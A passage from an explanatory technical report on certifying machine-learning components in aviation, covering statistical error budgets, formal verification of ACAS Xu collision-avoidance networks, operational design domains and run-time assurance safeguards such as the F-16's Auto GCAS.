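C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i pictures are the misses. The sum reaches the limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, or one missed picture in ten, which lowers the probability of failure to 5 × 10⁻⁵, or one missed sign in 20,000. Checking the network with a tolerance of 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and a 0.1% chance of being wrong takes 26,393 independent samples by Hoeffding's inequality.

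The method assigns a probability to software errors, which aviation practice does not do. Pai argues that a frozen network receives images drawn from some distribution, so its wrong answers have a long-run frequency. This makes sense as long as the distribution stays the same.

The assumption of independence is harder to defend. According to the paper's figures for speed, braking and the pilot's reaction time, the system has only about 1.2 seconds to collect its 12 pictures, and the aircraft moves 19 metres in that time. If the network misses a dirty sign once, it will probably miss it again a tenth of a second later. Suppose that, for one sign in a thousand, the network misses the sign in all 12 pictures. Its miss rate per picture rises by only about 0.001, but the system fails in at least one taxi operation in a thousand, which is five times the limit.

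Pai concedes that the pictures are not independent. The paper assumes independence only to set requirements and says that engineers must verify the component on realistic, correlated sequences. The requirement for the whole taxi operation therefore matters most. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that the system meets it, engineers would need about 15,000 independent taxi operations in which the system recognised signs without a failure.

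The same calculation for a landing shows how much the result depends on assuming that errors are independent. Suppose losing the runway is catastrophic and each flight lasts two hours and ends in one landing. The limit of 10⁻⁹ per hour then allows 2 × 10⁻⁹ per landing. With the same vote over 12 pictures, a network could miss the runway in 2.2% of them, or one in 45, and still meet this limit according to the formula. A failure rate of only one landing in 500 million is not credible for such a network, because fog or glare would affect all 12 pictures at once.

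Pai's calculation also leaves out false detections, and the paper acknowledges that this makes the requirements too optimistic. False detections may be the greater danger for a landing system. If the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway in seven of 12 pictures, the vote will confirm the taxiway as the runway.

### From the training computer to the aircraft

After the trained model passes its tests, engineers remove the parts needed only for training, convert the rest to another format and compile it for the aircraft's processor. Each step can alter the model's results, because computers round numbers. In a common 32-bit format, for example, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds first, because the format cannot hold 100,000,001. If it subtracts first, the answer is 1. A network performs millions of such operations, and two computers may order or round them differently.

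The model description connects the two halves of the W. It is meant to specify the trained model exactly enough that programmers can reproduce it without guessing. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes four increasingly strict levels of detail. The first gives only the mathematics, the second adds the number format, the third fixes the order of every operation, and the fourth specifies which hardware instructions carry out the operations. At the fourth level, the aircraft's version should give exactly the same output as the original.

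The aircraft's version of the network does not always have to match the trained model exactly. Suppose the average error may be at most 3% and the trained model achieves 1.9%. If none of the aircraft version's answers differs from the trained model's by more than 1.1 percentage points, its average error cannot exceed 3%. The paper derives similar margins for other measures. Classification needs more care because a tiny difference can change the answer when the network gives "runway" and "taxiway" almost equal probabilities.

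The engineers then repeat the tests on the aircraft's computer and connect the model to the real sensors. EASA expects existing guidance to cover most of the software work, but graphics processors need separate guidance because their internal timing can vary and their parts can interfere with one another. These tests can catch a bad conversion or a program that runs too slowly, but they will not reveal a wrong rule the original model learned.

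### A learned estimate of a helicopter's weight

*Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (Valot, Mechouche and colleagues, 2026) applies the second V to a narrow task, estimating a helicopter's weight. Helicopters have no on-board scale, so operators add up cautious figures for the weights of the empty aircraft, crew, fuel and payload. A better estimate would improve terrain warnings and help mechanics judge how much life a part has left. The network estimates the weight from 14 measurements, including speed, altitude and engine power, each taken 25 times over about 12 seconds of the take-off. The project assumes assurance level C.

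Nobody can write down the correct weight for each combination of measurements in advance, so the performance requirements are statistical. R² is the share of the variation in true weight that the estimates account for.

| Requirement | Limit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error, as a share of maximum take-off weight | Below 3% | 1.9% |
| R² | Above 80% | 84.9% |
| Average error, upper end of the 99% confidence range | Below 3.15% | Below 2% |
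| R², lower end of the 99% confidence range | Above 76% | Above 82.8% |
| Output on the aircraft's computer | Identical to the trained model's | Identical in 8 of 9 configurations |

The confidence ranges come from bootstrapping, which means resampling the test results 10,000 times and measuring how much the averages vary. The test set has 2,110 samples, and a separate formula in the paper gives a minimum of 1,811. The inputs printed for that formula would give a minimum of more than 18,000 if they were on the same scale as the 1.9% error, but the scales probably differ, because the bootstrap range supports the smaller figure. Both methods treat the samples as independent, so the evidence is weaker than the count suggests if many of the take-offs were by the same few helicopters.

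An average can also hide rare, large errors. An error of 15% of maximum weight in one take-off out of 500 would add only 0.03 percentage points to the average error. The requirements do not limit the largest error, which may matter more than the average for a terrain warning. The true weights used for training and testing may also be a weakness, because they cannot have come from an on-board scale and any consistent error in them would go unnoticed.

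The evidence for the implementation is stronger. The engineers replaced some of the network's internal functions with simpler ones that cap their output, and used a formal method to show that no intermediate value can leave its permitted range. They compared the aircraft's version with the trained model on two processors. The one configuration that failed used an instruction that multiplies and adds in a single step, so it rounds once where the original rounds twice. The outputs matched when the engineers switched that instruction off. The comparison covers only the inputs in the test set, so it does not prove that the two versions agree on every possible input.

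Valot and colleagues store the weights separately from the program, so a manufacturer could install a retrained network without changing any code. The manufacturer would still have to redo the performance tests, because the weights determine what the network does.

The project left several parts of the system for later, including a second learned model meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. This model learns from unlabelled data, so it is outside the scope of the draft standard. The engineers also measured typical running times but did not calculate the longest possible running time, which a certification project would need.

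### When the network's output changes its next input

Unlike the weight estimator, which reports on a take-off without affecting it, a learned controller influences its next input. If it turns the aircraft left, the runway moves right in the next image.

This makes recorded test data less useful. Recordings of pilots' approaches mostly contain the positions pilots get into. A controller that makes a small mistake may end up in a position that pilots rarely reach, where it has had little training and is more likely to make another mistake. Suppose it issues 600 commands during an approach and gets one in 10,000 wrong in familiar positions. If mistakes didn't affect later commands, the expected number of wrong commands per approach would be 0.06. If the first mistake led to a position where every later command was also wrong, the expected number would be about 18. In this worst case, the expected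 number of wrong commands grows roughly with the square of the number of commands issued.

Feedback can also correct mistakes. Suppose every command multiplies the aircraft's deviation from its path by a factor a and adds a new error of 0.1 metres. The deviation never exceeds one metre if a is 0.9, but reaches almost four kilometres after 600 commands if a is 1.01. Each command adds the same error in both cases, so measuring that error cannot show whether the aircraft will stay on its path.

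The natural test case is therefore a whole approach flown by the controller. A retrained controller flies differently, so engineers have to repeat the tests for each version, which in practice means using a simulator. Running 18,400 independent simulated landings is feasible, so large samples are easier to get than with real pictures. But the resulting error rate applies to the simulator. If its gusts are gentler than real ones, running more landings will make the estimate more precise but won't correct for that difference.

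Reinforcement learning, in which a controller improves by trial and error, has no labelled answers. Engineers instead write a reward that scores the controller's actions, and a badly chosen reward can teach the wrong behaviour, just as a wrong label can. For instance, a controller rewarded for smooth flying might score well by responding too slowly to a gust.

Formal analysis can find faults that testing misses, because it can check every input in a chosen range. Cofer (2023) presented such an analysis of a Boeing neural network for avoiding collisions. The network always turned away from another aircraft that was flying in the same direction and was less than 2,750 metres away. When the other aircraft was approaching and had reached the minimum distance, the network did not turn away, which its developers had not intended. The analysis covered only single decisions, so it could prove that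 an aircraft starts to turn but not that it will turn far enough. An analysis of the whole encounter would also have to include the movements of both aircraft.

### What the draft standard adds to the existing ones

EUROCAE and SAE International are jointly writing ED-324, whose American designation is ARP6983. Their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes a new unit of assurance called the machine learning constituent, which consists of one or more models and the software that prepares their inputs and processes their outputs. For the runway camera, the constituent would include the program that crops and brightens the picture. An error in that program can make the network's output wrong, just as a wrong weight can, so the engineers have to test the program and the network together.

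The draft adds a layer between the standards for whole systems and those for software and hardware. It covers the machine-learning constituent's requirements, data, model design and verification, after which DO-178C or its hardware equivalent applies. The number of objectives that apply depends on how severe a failure would be. The first edition covers only models trained on labelled examples and frozen before service, and only up to level C. It leaves reinforcement learning to a second edition.

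Not everyone agrees on how much of this is necessary. The FAA prefers to use existing processes except where they are clearly inadequate, and one case supports this approach. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer report in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that the FAA and Collins Aerospace agreed on how to show compliance for the neural network that recommends cruise altitudes. Collins described the network's design, data, training and test results, and the FAA accepted this kind of evidence under the current rules. The FAA did not treat the network more leniently for being a small part of a larger system.

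The case for a new standard rests on the old standards' assumption that people write the requirements and design the program, so that other people can check one against the other. In its 2021 statement of concerns, the committee argued that these standards were not designed for behaviour that comes from data. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the statement's other concerns include gaps in training data, unintended behaviour and the difficulty of explaining a model's answers. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the publisher's page for the statement, gives its purpose as understanding "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used". The committee therefore started by assuming that a gap exists, although its reasons are sound for software above level D.

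The Collins project does not refute them, because its altitude function only gives advice and is at level D, where the missing trace breaks no rule. The network also replaces a conventional algorithm that takes too much computing power, which presumably lets the engineers calculate the right answer for any input. Engineers have no such algorithm for finding a runway in a picture. The helicopter project suggests a position both sides could accept. It reused DO-178C for most of the second V, treating the requirements for the learned component as ordinary high-level software requirements, so the gap is mainly in the first V.

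The FAA also objects that the draft concentrates on how a model is developed and not enough on the model that ends up in the aircraft. It wants applicants to state and demonstrate properties of the finished model, such as its expected error, the statistical confidence in that figure and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. The objection is fair, since a careful process can produce a poor network. But tests of the finished model depend on the quality of the test data, and only records of the process can show where those data came from.

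Neither approach settles how much evidence is enough. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) notes that EASA sets objectives without specifying the tools or methods for meeting them. NASA's *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (2024) explicitly leaves open what evidence is enough for a given level of criticality. For now, applicants have to propose their own thresholds, as the helicopter engineers did with their 99% confidence range, and persuade the authority to accept them.

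## Operating domain: why a small one can be checked completely

Applicants need statistical thresholds because a test set covers only some of the cases a learned component will meet. The operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions in which the component is designed to work. If the ODD is small enough, engineers can test every case in it rather than a sample. Researchers have come close to this for collision avoidance, where the networks take only a few numbers as input.

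### How engineers write an ODD

EASA wants applicants to describe the operating conditions of the whole system and, in more detail, the ODD of each learned component, but it does not prescribe a format. Werner and colleagues propose a table in which each row lists a condition, its values and whether the ODD includes or excludes it. For a learned component, the row also lists how often each value should occur and which sensor measures it.

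They tried this on PYCASX, a research system that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. One learned component recommends turns and another recommends climbs and descents. These are some of the rows for the whole system and for the vertical component:

| Condition | Included or excluded | Values | Applies to |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altitude | Included | 10,000 to 66,000 feet | Whole system |
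| Adverse weather | Excluded | Any | Whole system |
| Terrain and structures | Excluded | Any | Whole system |
| Vertical speed of each aircraft | Included | Up to 5,000 feet per minute, up or down | Both |
| Difference in altitude | Included | Up to 10,000 feet | Vertical component |
| Time until the aircraft are too close | Included | 0 to 60 seconds | Vertical component |
| Pilot's reaction time | Included | 0 seconds | Vertical component |

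The vertical component needs only the difference in altitude, and the range of that difference follows from other rows. Two aircraft that each climb or descend toward the other at 5,000 feet per minute close a vertical gap of 10,000 feet in 60 seconds.

The system has to work in every combination of included values, and the crew must not use it in excluded conditions. Developers assume that any condition missing from the table has no effect, and they have to confirm this later because readers can't tell from the table whether a missing condition is harmless or was forgotten. An earlier ODD for the same task, from an EASA research project, has six entries, compared with 16 in Werner and colleagues' ODD. It omits the type of aircraft, so it would include helicopters. It also omits how fast the aircraft can turn, which can change the best advice.

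The longer table gives a reaction time of zero, which Werner and colleagues took from earlier research. Read literally, this value excludes every flight with a human pilot, so an applicant who kept it would have evidence that doesn't apply to any of those flights.

Separate ranges for each parameter also allow combinations that cannot occur. An airliner can fly at 40,000 feet or at 140 knots, but not both at once. A good ODD therefore includes rules that link its parameters, and these are much harder to write than the ranges.

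### Coverage and domains derived from data

Engineers use the ODD to decide what data to collect. They check whether the data span each parameter's range, include the important combinations and roughly match the proportions found in service. EASA asks for every pair of conditions to be covered, which is a modest requirement. If ten parameters are each divided into ten bands, there are 45 pairs of parameters and 4,500 combinations of two bands, which a few hundred well-chosen samples could cover. Covering every combination of all ten parameters would take at least ten billion samples.

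The proportions are harder to check. Werner and colleagues could state them only for conditions with a single fixed value, because the other proportions depend on data nobody had collected yet. If engineers later take the proportions from their own data, a dataset collected mostly in good weather will appear representative.

Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, derive the whole domain from recorded flights. Their method places a bell-shaped function around each recorded state, with a value of 1 at the state itself and lower values further away. It then combines the values αᵢ that all the records give to a new state x:

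α(x) = 1 − (1 − α₁(x)) · (1 − α₂(x)) · … · (1 − α_N(x))

If two records give a state the values 0.5 and 0.6 and the others give it almost zero, the combined value is 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8. The state belongs to the domain if this value reaches a threshold, which the engineers set using records they held back. They can also supply states known to lie outside the domain, and the method narrows the nearby functions until the domain excludes those states.

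The researchers tested the method on 622,110 recorded states for vertical collision avoidance and 385,925 for horizontal. More than 99% of the test states it accepted were inside the known domain. But it accepted only 59% of the test states inside the vertical domain and 46% of those inside the horizontal one, because large parts of both domains had no recorded states.

The method is at least better than a convex hull, which is the tightest shape with no dents or holes that contains all the records, and so includes any gaps between them. When the researchers removed a region from the vertical data, the convex hull wrongly accepted 55% of test points there, compared with 4% for their method. Supplying the removed states as known exclusions reduced their method's rate to 0.6%.

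Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that a domain built this way reflects where aircraft have flown, which may differ from where it is safe to fly. The domain would include approaches that were too fast if crews often flew them, and it might leave out a rare but manageable emergency. The method is useful for finding gaps in an ODD that experts have written, but it cannot replace their judgement about which conditions are safe.

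### A table too large for the aircraft

ACAS Xu is the uncrewed-aircraft version of the ACAS X collision-avoidance system. Its developers modelled an encounter as a Markov decision process, in which the probability of each next situation depends only on the present situation and the action taken. A computer then worked backwards from the possible outcomes to score every action in every listed situation. The scores reflect the risk of collision and a penalty for unnecessary alerts.

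The result is a table with seven inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its relative heading, both speeds, the time until the two are at the same height, and the previous advice. For each combination, the table scores five options, which are a weak or strong turn to the left or right and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

*On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original calculation fills hundreds of gigabytes and that even a heavily reduced table exceeds 2 GB. Recent versions of one flight management computer have only 512 MB of memory. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian (2018) trained neural networks to approximate the table, cutting the storage by a factor of 1,000.

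Unlike the runway camera, this network has an exact specification. Engineers can compare its answer with the table's for every situation in the table. This comparison can show only that the network matches the table, because whether the table's advice prevents collisions depends on the model of encounters the table is based on.

### What Reluplex proved

Testing table entries does not check the values between them. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) applied a program of the same name to 45 early ACAS Xu networks. The program can prove that a property holds for every input in a range. Each network had 300 internal nodes. A node adds up its weighted inputs and passes on the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

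A network with two nodes is enough to illustrate the idea. Suppose its output is:

y = max(0, x) + max(0, 1 − x)

To prove that y never falls below 1, engineers can check each combination of the two nodes being on (passing on their sums) or off (giving zero). If both are on, x lies between 0 and 1 and y is 1. If only the first is on, y equals x, which is at least 1. If only the second is on, y equals 1 − x, which is at least 1. The nodes cannot both be off, because x would have to be below 0 and above 1. These four cases cover every possible x, whereas a million tests would still leave values untested.

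With n nodes there are up to 2ⁿ cases, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 nodes. Reluplex avoids most of them. It searches for an input that breaks the property, and lets nodes temporarily violate their on-off rule while it adjusts the numbers. It splits a node into two cases only after repeated adjustments fail. Katz and colleagues found that it often needed to split only about a tenth of the nodes. But in the worst case each extra node still doubles the work, and no known method avoids such growth for all networks.

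The researchers checked ten properties, including these:

| Property | Networks | Result | Computing time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No "clear of conflict" with an aircraft directly ahead (two versions) | 42 for each version | Proved for all | 11 hours |
| "Strong right" if an aircraft is near and approaching from the left | 1 | Proved | 5 hours |
| Favourable score for "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is distant and much slower | 45 | Proved for 41, no answer in time for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
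| Only "weak left" or "clear of conflict" after "weak left", with large vertical separation | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| No strong turn with large vertical separation | 1 | No answer in time | Not given |

Six of the ten properties held on every network tested. Another property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers judged the behaviour acceptable because it came from a deliberate preference for repeating the previous advice. So the property itself was wrong, which is a risk whenever engineers check a list of properties instead of a complete specification.

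The proofs also have a small gap because Reluplex uses ordinary computer arithmetic, which rounds numbers. Its safeguards limit the rounding error but do not rule out a wrong result.

### From single advisories to whole encounters

The Reluplex proofs, like Cofer's analysis of the Boeing network, cover only single decisions. Bak and Tran therefore analysed whole encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022). They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience to the advice and another aircraft flying straight ahead, which should have made the networks' task easy.

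The analysis divided the near-collisions, in which the aircraft are at the same height and less than 500 feet apart, into about 1.27 million groups. For each group, a program worked out where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It rounded those positions to a grid, ran the network on each, and kept those where the network would have given the advice that led to the near-collision. It repeated this, going back one second at a time. If no earlier positions remained, the group was unreachable. If the program got back to the aircraft's first contact, it had found a path to a near-collision.

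It usually found one in less than a minute, and the original networks failed in the same encounters without any rounding. In one case, the aircraft was already moving out of the other's path when the network turned it back into that path. Random simulation is much worse at finding such cases. Bak and Tran found about 17 near-collisions in 1.5 million simulated encounters between aircraft staying at the same height, but on average only one in about 21 million when the height difference was changing.

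Bak and Tran did get a proof once they narrowed the domain. For an aircraft flying at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second, they checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a near-collision, provided the system rounds its inputs. At 964 feet per second, they found a near-collision again. The proven domain starts at about 590 knots, so it is little use for most uncrewed aircraft. They tested the networks but not the table the networks came from, so the faults could come from either.

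### Safety Nets

Engineers can also make a network match its table exactly, which is the aim of the Safety Nets that Christensen and colleagues built at the German Aerospace Center. The engineers run the trained network on every entry in the table and store the correct answer wherever the network gets it wrong. In flight, the system checks these corrections first and uses the network only if it finds nothing there.

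The engineers train and test the network on the whole table, because it only has to memorise a finite list. This would be a serious mistake for the runway camera, whose network must handle pictures it has never seen. A poor network is acceptable here, since it only makes the list of corrections longer. The gap between performance in development and in service, which is hard to bound for large networks, is zero for the entries in the table.

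The study used simplified, open-source versions of the collision-avoidance systems:

| | Horizontal | Vertical |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
| Table entries per network | 53,792 | 4,053,465 |
| Entries the networks get right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Total | 4.76 MiB | 222.83 MiB |

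The study demonstrates exact agreement with a table, but not yet a large saving of memory. Its simplified tables have about 2.2 million entries for the horizontal system and 36.5 million for the vertical one, so storing the best advice for each entry in one byte would take about 2 MiB and 35 MiB. Both Safety Nets are larger than that. They use about 1/860 and 1/18 of the 4 GiB that Christensen and colleagues give for a full ACAS X table, but that table is far larger than the simplified ones. The researchers estimate that a more compact list would shrink the vertical system to 20 MiB, a modest saving over the 35 MiB table. They also expect a full-scale version to be considerably larger than their prototypes.

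### Grid points and the regions between them

The guarantee applies to the grid points, which are the exact combinations of values listed in the table. The horizontal table lists directions nine degrees apart. A network might correctly advise a left turn for an aircraft at 0 degrees and at 9 degrees, yet give "clear of conflict" at 5 degrees, where nobody tested it.

Safety Nets avoid this by rounding every measurement to the nearest grid point, so the network never receives an untested input. For example, the system gives the advice for 9 degrees when the other aircraft is at 5. At a distance of 56,000 feet, rounding the direction can misplace the aircraft by up to 4,400 feet. The original system blends the scores of neighbouring entries, so its advice between grid points may differ from the rounded advice. Rounding makes the system's behaviour completely known, but engineers still have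 to show that the rounded advice is safe, for instance by analysing whole encounters as Bak and Tran did.

The alternative is to check the regions themselves. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier Safety Net that divided the inputs into 304,000 boxes and used formal tools, including Reluplex, to check every point inside each box. If the tools could not confirm that the network agreed with the table throughout a box, the system used the table there. This guarantee is stronger, but it covered only aircraft at the same height, each flying at one fixed speed.

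### When a complete check is possible

These checks worked because the networks had few inputs, the table supplied the right answer for each case, and the engineers could reduce the inputs to a finite grid. The number of inputs is usually the first obstacle, because each new parameter multiplies the number of cases. The count below starts with one horizontal network from the Safety Nets study and adds parameters, assuming 20 possible values for each speed and a million checks per second.

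| Parameters | Cases | Time to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance, direction and heading of one other aircraft | 53,792 | 0.05 seconds |
| Adding the aircraft's own speed | 1.1 million | 1 second |
| Adding the other aircraft's speed | 21.5 million | 22 seconds |
| Adding a second aircraft, with the same four parameters | 2.3 × 10¹³ | 268 days |
| Adding a third | 2.5 × 10¹⁹ | 790,000 years |

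PYCASX calculates advice for each nearby aircraft separately, which avoids the jump in size that a second aircraft would otherwise cause. An ordinary program picks the strongest advice if the results do not conflict. This keeps the learned components small enough to check, but engineers still have to show that avoiding one aircraft does not steer the plane towards another.

The runway camera meets none of the three conditions. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible versions, a finite number but far too many for any computer to check. Reducing the picture to two shades would still leave about 10³⁰¹⁰. A grid of distance, height, sunlight and rain would not cover every picture either, because each point on it corresponds to countless pictures with different paving, shadows and dirt on the lens.

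Engineers also have no table of right answers for the camera. Tools for verifying image networks are under development, and *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) proposes one based on Reluplex. But such a tool needs a property to prove, and engineers have no written rule for recognising a runway. They can prove narrower properties, for instance that slightly brightening one particular picture moves the reported corners by no more than a few pixels.

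Part of the landing system may still be small enough to check completely. If a second network turned the reported runway position into steering commands, it might need only the sideways distance, height, speed and heading. Engineers could check that network over its whole range of inputs, but the proof would assume that the camera had reported the right position.

A system that manages a whole flight has far more inputs, including fuel, weight, weather, other traffic, controllers' instructions and the condition of the aircraft. Twenty parameters with ten values each would give 10²⁰ cases, which would take about three million years to check at the same speed. The order of events matters too, because an engine failure before a diversion calls for different decisions from one after it.

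Writing the specification is even harder. With a sick passenger on board, thunderstorms over the nearest airport and fuel for 40 minutes, experienced pilots might disagree about where to land. Developers could let a computer score the options, as they did for collision avoidance, but they would first have to assign a penalty to every outcome and a probability to every event.

The domain of such a system is also harder to narrow. PYCASX can exclude terrain because a separate system warns of it, and it can exclude bad weather if the crew stops using PYCASX in those conditions. Automation that replaces the crew has to handle both, or hand over to something that can. Even if it included a collision-avoidance component that had been checked at every grid point, engineers would still need separate evidence for the part that decides what to do when that component advises a descent and the terrain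 warning system advises a climb.

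## Safeguards outside the learned component: monitors, backup control and pilots

When engineers cannot fully check a learned component, they can put a safeguard outside it that blocks dangerous commands or takes over control. Collins Aerospace's slide presentation *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) argues that the learned part may still contain surprises, but the architecture around it keeps them from affecting safety. The UK Military Aviation Authority's *Use of Artificial Intelligence within Systems and Equipment subject to MRP design* (2025) recommends making AI parts less critical by design, for example with safety monitors built by traditional methods.

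The case depends on three premises: the safeguard detects danger in time, a safe alternative still exists at that moment, and the safeguard does not fail together with the component it guards. The same premises apply whether the safeguard is a computer or a pilot.

### Run-time assurance, step by step

Engineers call the automatic version of this design run-time assurance, because the checking happens in flight. The main standard is ASTM's F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only uncrewed aircraft. The current edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems Containing* (2021), covers aircraft systems in general and offers run-time assurance as an alternative to the usual assurance work during development. *ASTM F3269*, by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, describes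 the draft of the 2021 edition, which they helped write.

Suppose a learned controller uses the runway camera to steer an aircraft down an approach. The design then works like this:

1. The learned controller, which the standard calls the complex function, issues a command, such as a turn to the left.
2. An input manager checks the sensor readings for inconsistencies before the trusted parts use them.
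3. A safety monitor compares the aircraft's behaviour with limits that the designers set in advance. It may also check the controller's commands directly.
4. If the aircraft crosses a limit, the monitor selects a backup, and a switch gives it control.
5. The backup, or recovery function, brings the aircraft into a safe state, for instance by climbing away from the runway.
6. The switch may return control to the learned controller once the aircraft is well inside the limits. If it did so right at the limit, control could flip rapidly back and forth.

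Every part except the learned controller has to be trustworthy. The monitor, switch and backup need the assurance level that the controller's function would otherwise require, which is level A if a failure could be catastrophic. The design therefore moves the most demanding assurance work to parts that engineers can specify and trace by ordinary methods. The learned controller may even be a commercial product whose source code the applicant has never seen. The standard also aims to let manufacturers upgrade the controller after approval with as little recertification as possible.

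The designers must also show that, at every point where the learned controller operates, a monitor can detect its misbehaviour and a backup can keep the aircraft safe. Where either is missing, they must develop it or forbid the controller from operating there. For example, climbing away works as a backup at 500 feet on the approach, but not once the aircraft is on the runway and slowing down. That phase needs a different backup, such as ordinary automatic braking.

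The safe state a backup must reach depends on whether anyone is aboard. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German project for uncrewed cargo aircraft in which the safeguard ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, to keep it from reaching populated ground. It can be acceptable for a backup to bring down an uncrewed aircraft over fields, but it has to get an airliner to a runway.

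### How long the monitor can wait

An aircraft can be within all its limits even when it is too late to prevent a crash. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not hit anything yet but which no driver could stop in time. The monitor therefore has to switch to the backup control while the backup can still prevent an accident.

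A simplified calculation shows how much room this takes. Suppose an aircraft is descending at v metres per second, the backup takes effect after t seconds, and it then slows the descent by a metres per second every second. The height it needs to stop the descent is:

h = v·t + v² / (2a)

With a delay of two seconds and a slowing rate of 5 m/s², the results are:

| Descent rate | Height needed |
| --- | --- |
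| 5 m/s (a little steeper than a normal approach) | 12.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 80 m |
| 50 m/s | 350 m |
| 100 m/s | 1,200 m |

If designers let the controller descend at 50 metres per second instead of 5, the backup may need 28 times as much height. Limiting the controller's authority is therefore one way to keep a safe alternative available.

Real aircraft need a more detailed prediction. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, have the safeguard repeatedly simulate what would happen if the backup took over now. They express the remaining margin as:

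h_I(x) = min { h_b(φ_b(T, x)), min h(φ_b(θ, x)) for θ from 0 to T }

The aircraft's present state is x, and φ_b(θ, x) is its predicted state after θ seconds under the backup. The function h measures the distance to a limit, such as a minimum altitude. The function h_b indicates whether, after T seconds, the aircraft has reached a condition that the backup can maintain indefinitely, such as level flight. If h_I is zero or more, the backup can still keep the aircraft safe. But the prediction relies on a model of the aircraft, and Hobbs and colleagues note that the guarantee is invalid if the real aircraft behaves very differently from the model. Ice on the wings could cause such a difference.

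An older kind of safeguard switches abruptly from the controller to the backup. Singletary and colleagues blend the two commands instead:

command sent = (1 − λ) × controller's command + λ × backup's command

The weight given to the backup's command, λ, is 0 far from any limit and rises towards 1 as the margin shrinks. If the pilot commands 8 g, the backup commands 1 g and λ is 0.3, the aircraft pulls 5.9 g. The pilot keeps partial control and is less likely to be surprised by a sudden change.

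### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has the strongest record of saves. It has no learned component and protects a human pilot. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with the terrain, and if it predicts a collision, it rolls the wings level and pulls up.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor, in another aircraft, repeatedly radioed the student to recover. Auto GCAS took control and ended the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

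The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits Auto GCAS with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* puts the count at 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. The laboratory attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a controllable aircraft into the ground and claims that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these crashes. The saves support the design but cannot confirm the 98% figure, because that also depends on how many crashes the system failed to prevent.

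All three premises hold unusually well here. A computer with a terrain map can predict a collision, a fighter can pull up hard from almost any dive if it has enough height, and the computer keeps working if the pilot loses consciousness. A safeguard for an airliner would have to pull up more gently, so it would have to start earlier.

### Learned agents in the X-62A

In late 2022, the US defence research agency DARPA began testing learned air-combat agents in the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified so that experimental software can fly it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the agents had learned to dogfight in "billions" of simulations. They had much broader authority than a runway detector because they manoeuvred the whole aircraft.

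Safety pilots were the main safeguard in the published accounts. DARPA (2023) reported that the first flights carried a safety pilot and had no major problems, but differed in some ways from the simulations. Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place, reported 21 test flights, during which the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. In the later dogfights against a crewed F-16, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the safety pilots had their own means of disengaging the agents and did not need to use them during the dogfights. DARPA's programme manager declined to give the results because they were classified.

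The unused switch is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that a pilot would have used it in time. If 1,200 miles per hour was the closing speed, the aircraft would have covered 2,000 feet in 1.1 seconds. A pilot could hardly have recognised and corrected a sudden wrong turn in that time, so safety at the closest point depended more on the planned separation and the agents' behaviour in earlier tests.

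Test teams also make the safety pilot's job easier by restricting the controller. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) analyses a planned test of a neural network flying in formation with another aircraft. It explains that experiments stay within part of the test aircraft's full flight envelope, which leaves the pilot room to recover. The team would also plan and simulate every scenario beforehand. The crew of an airliner in service cannot rely on such preparation.

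Singletary and colleagues also flew their automatic safeguard on the X-62A, in 14 test scenarios over five flights. It kept the aircraft within limits on g-force, altitude and area, even when the pilot tried to break them. A human was at the controls, so the flights did not test the safeguard against a learned agent's mistakes. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) applied a similar safeguard to a neural network trained by trial and error, but only in a simulation of the X-62A.

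### Monitoring a camera's answers

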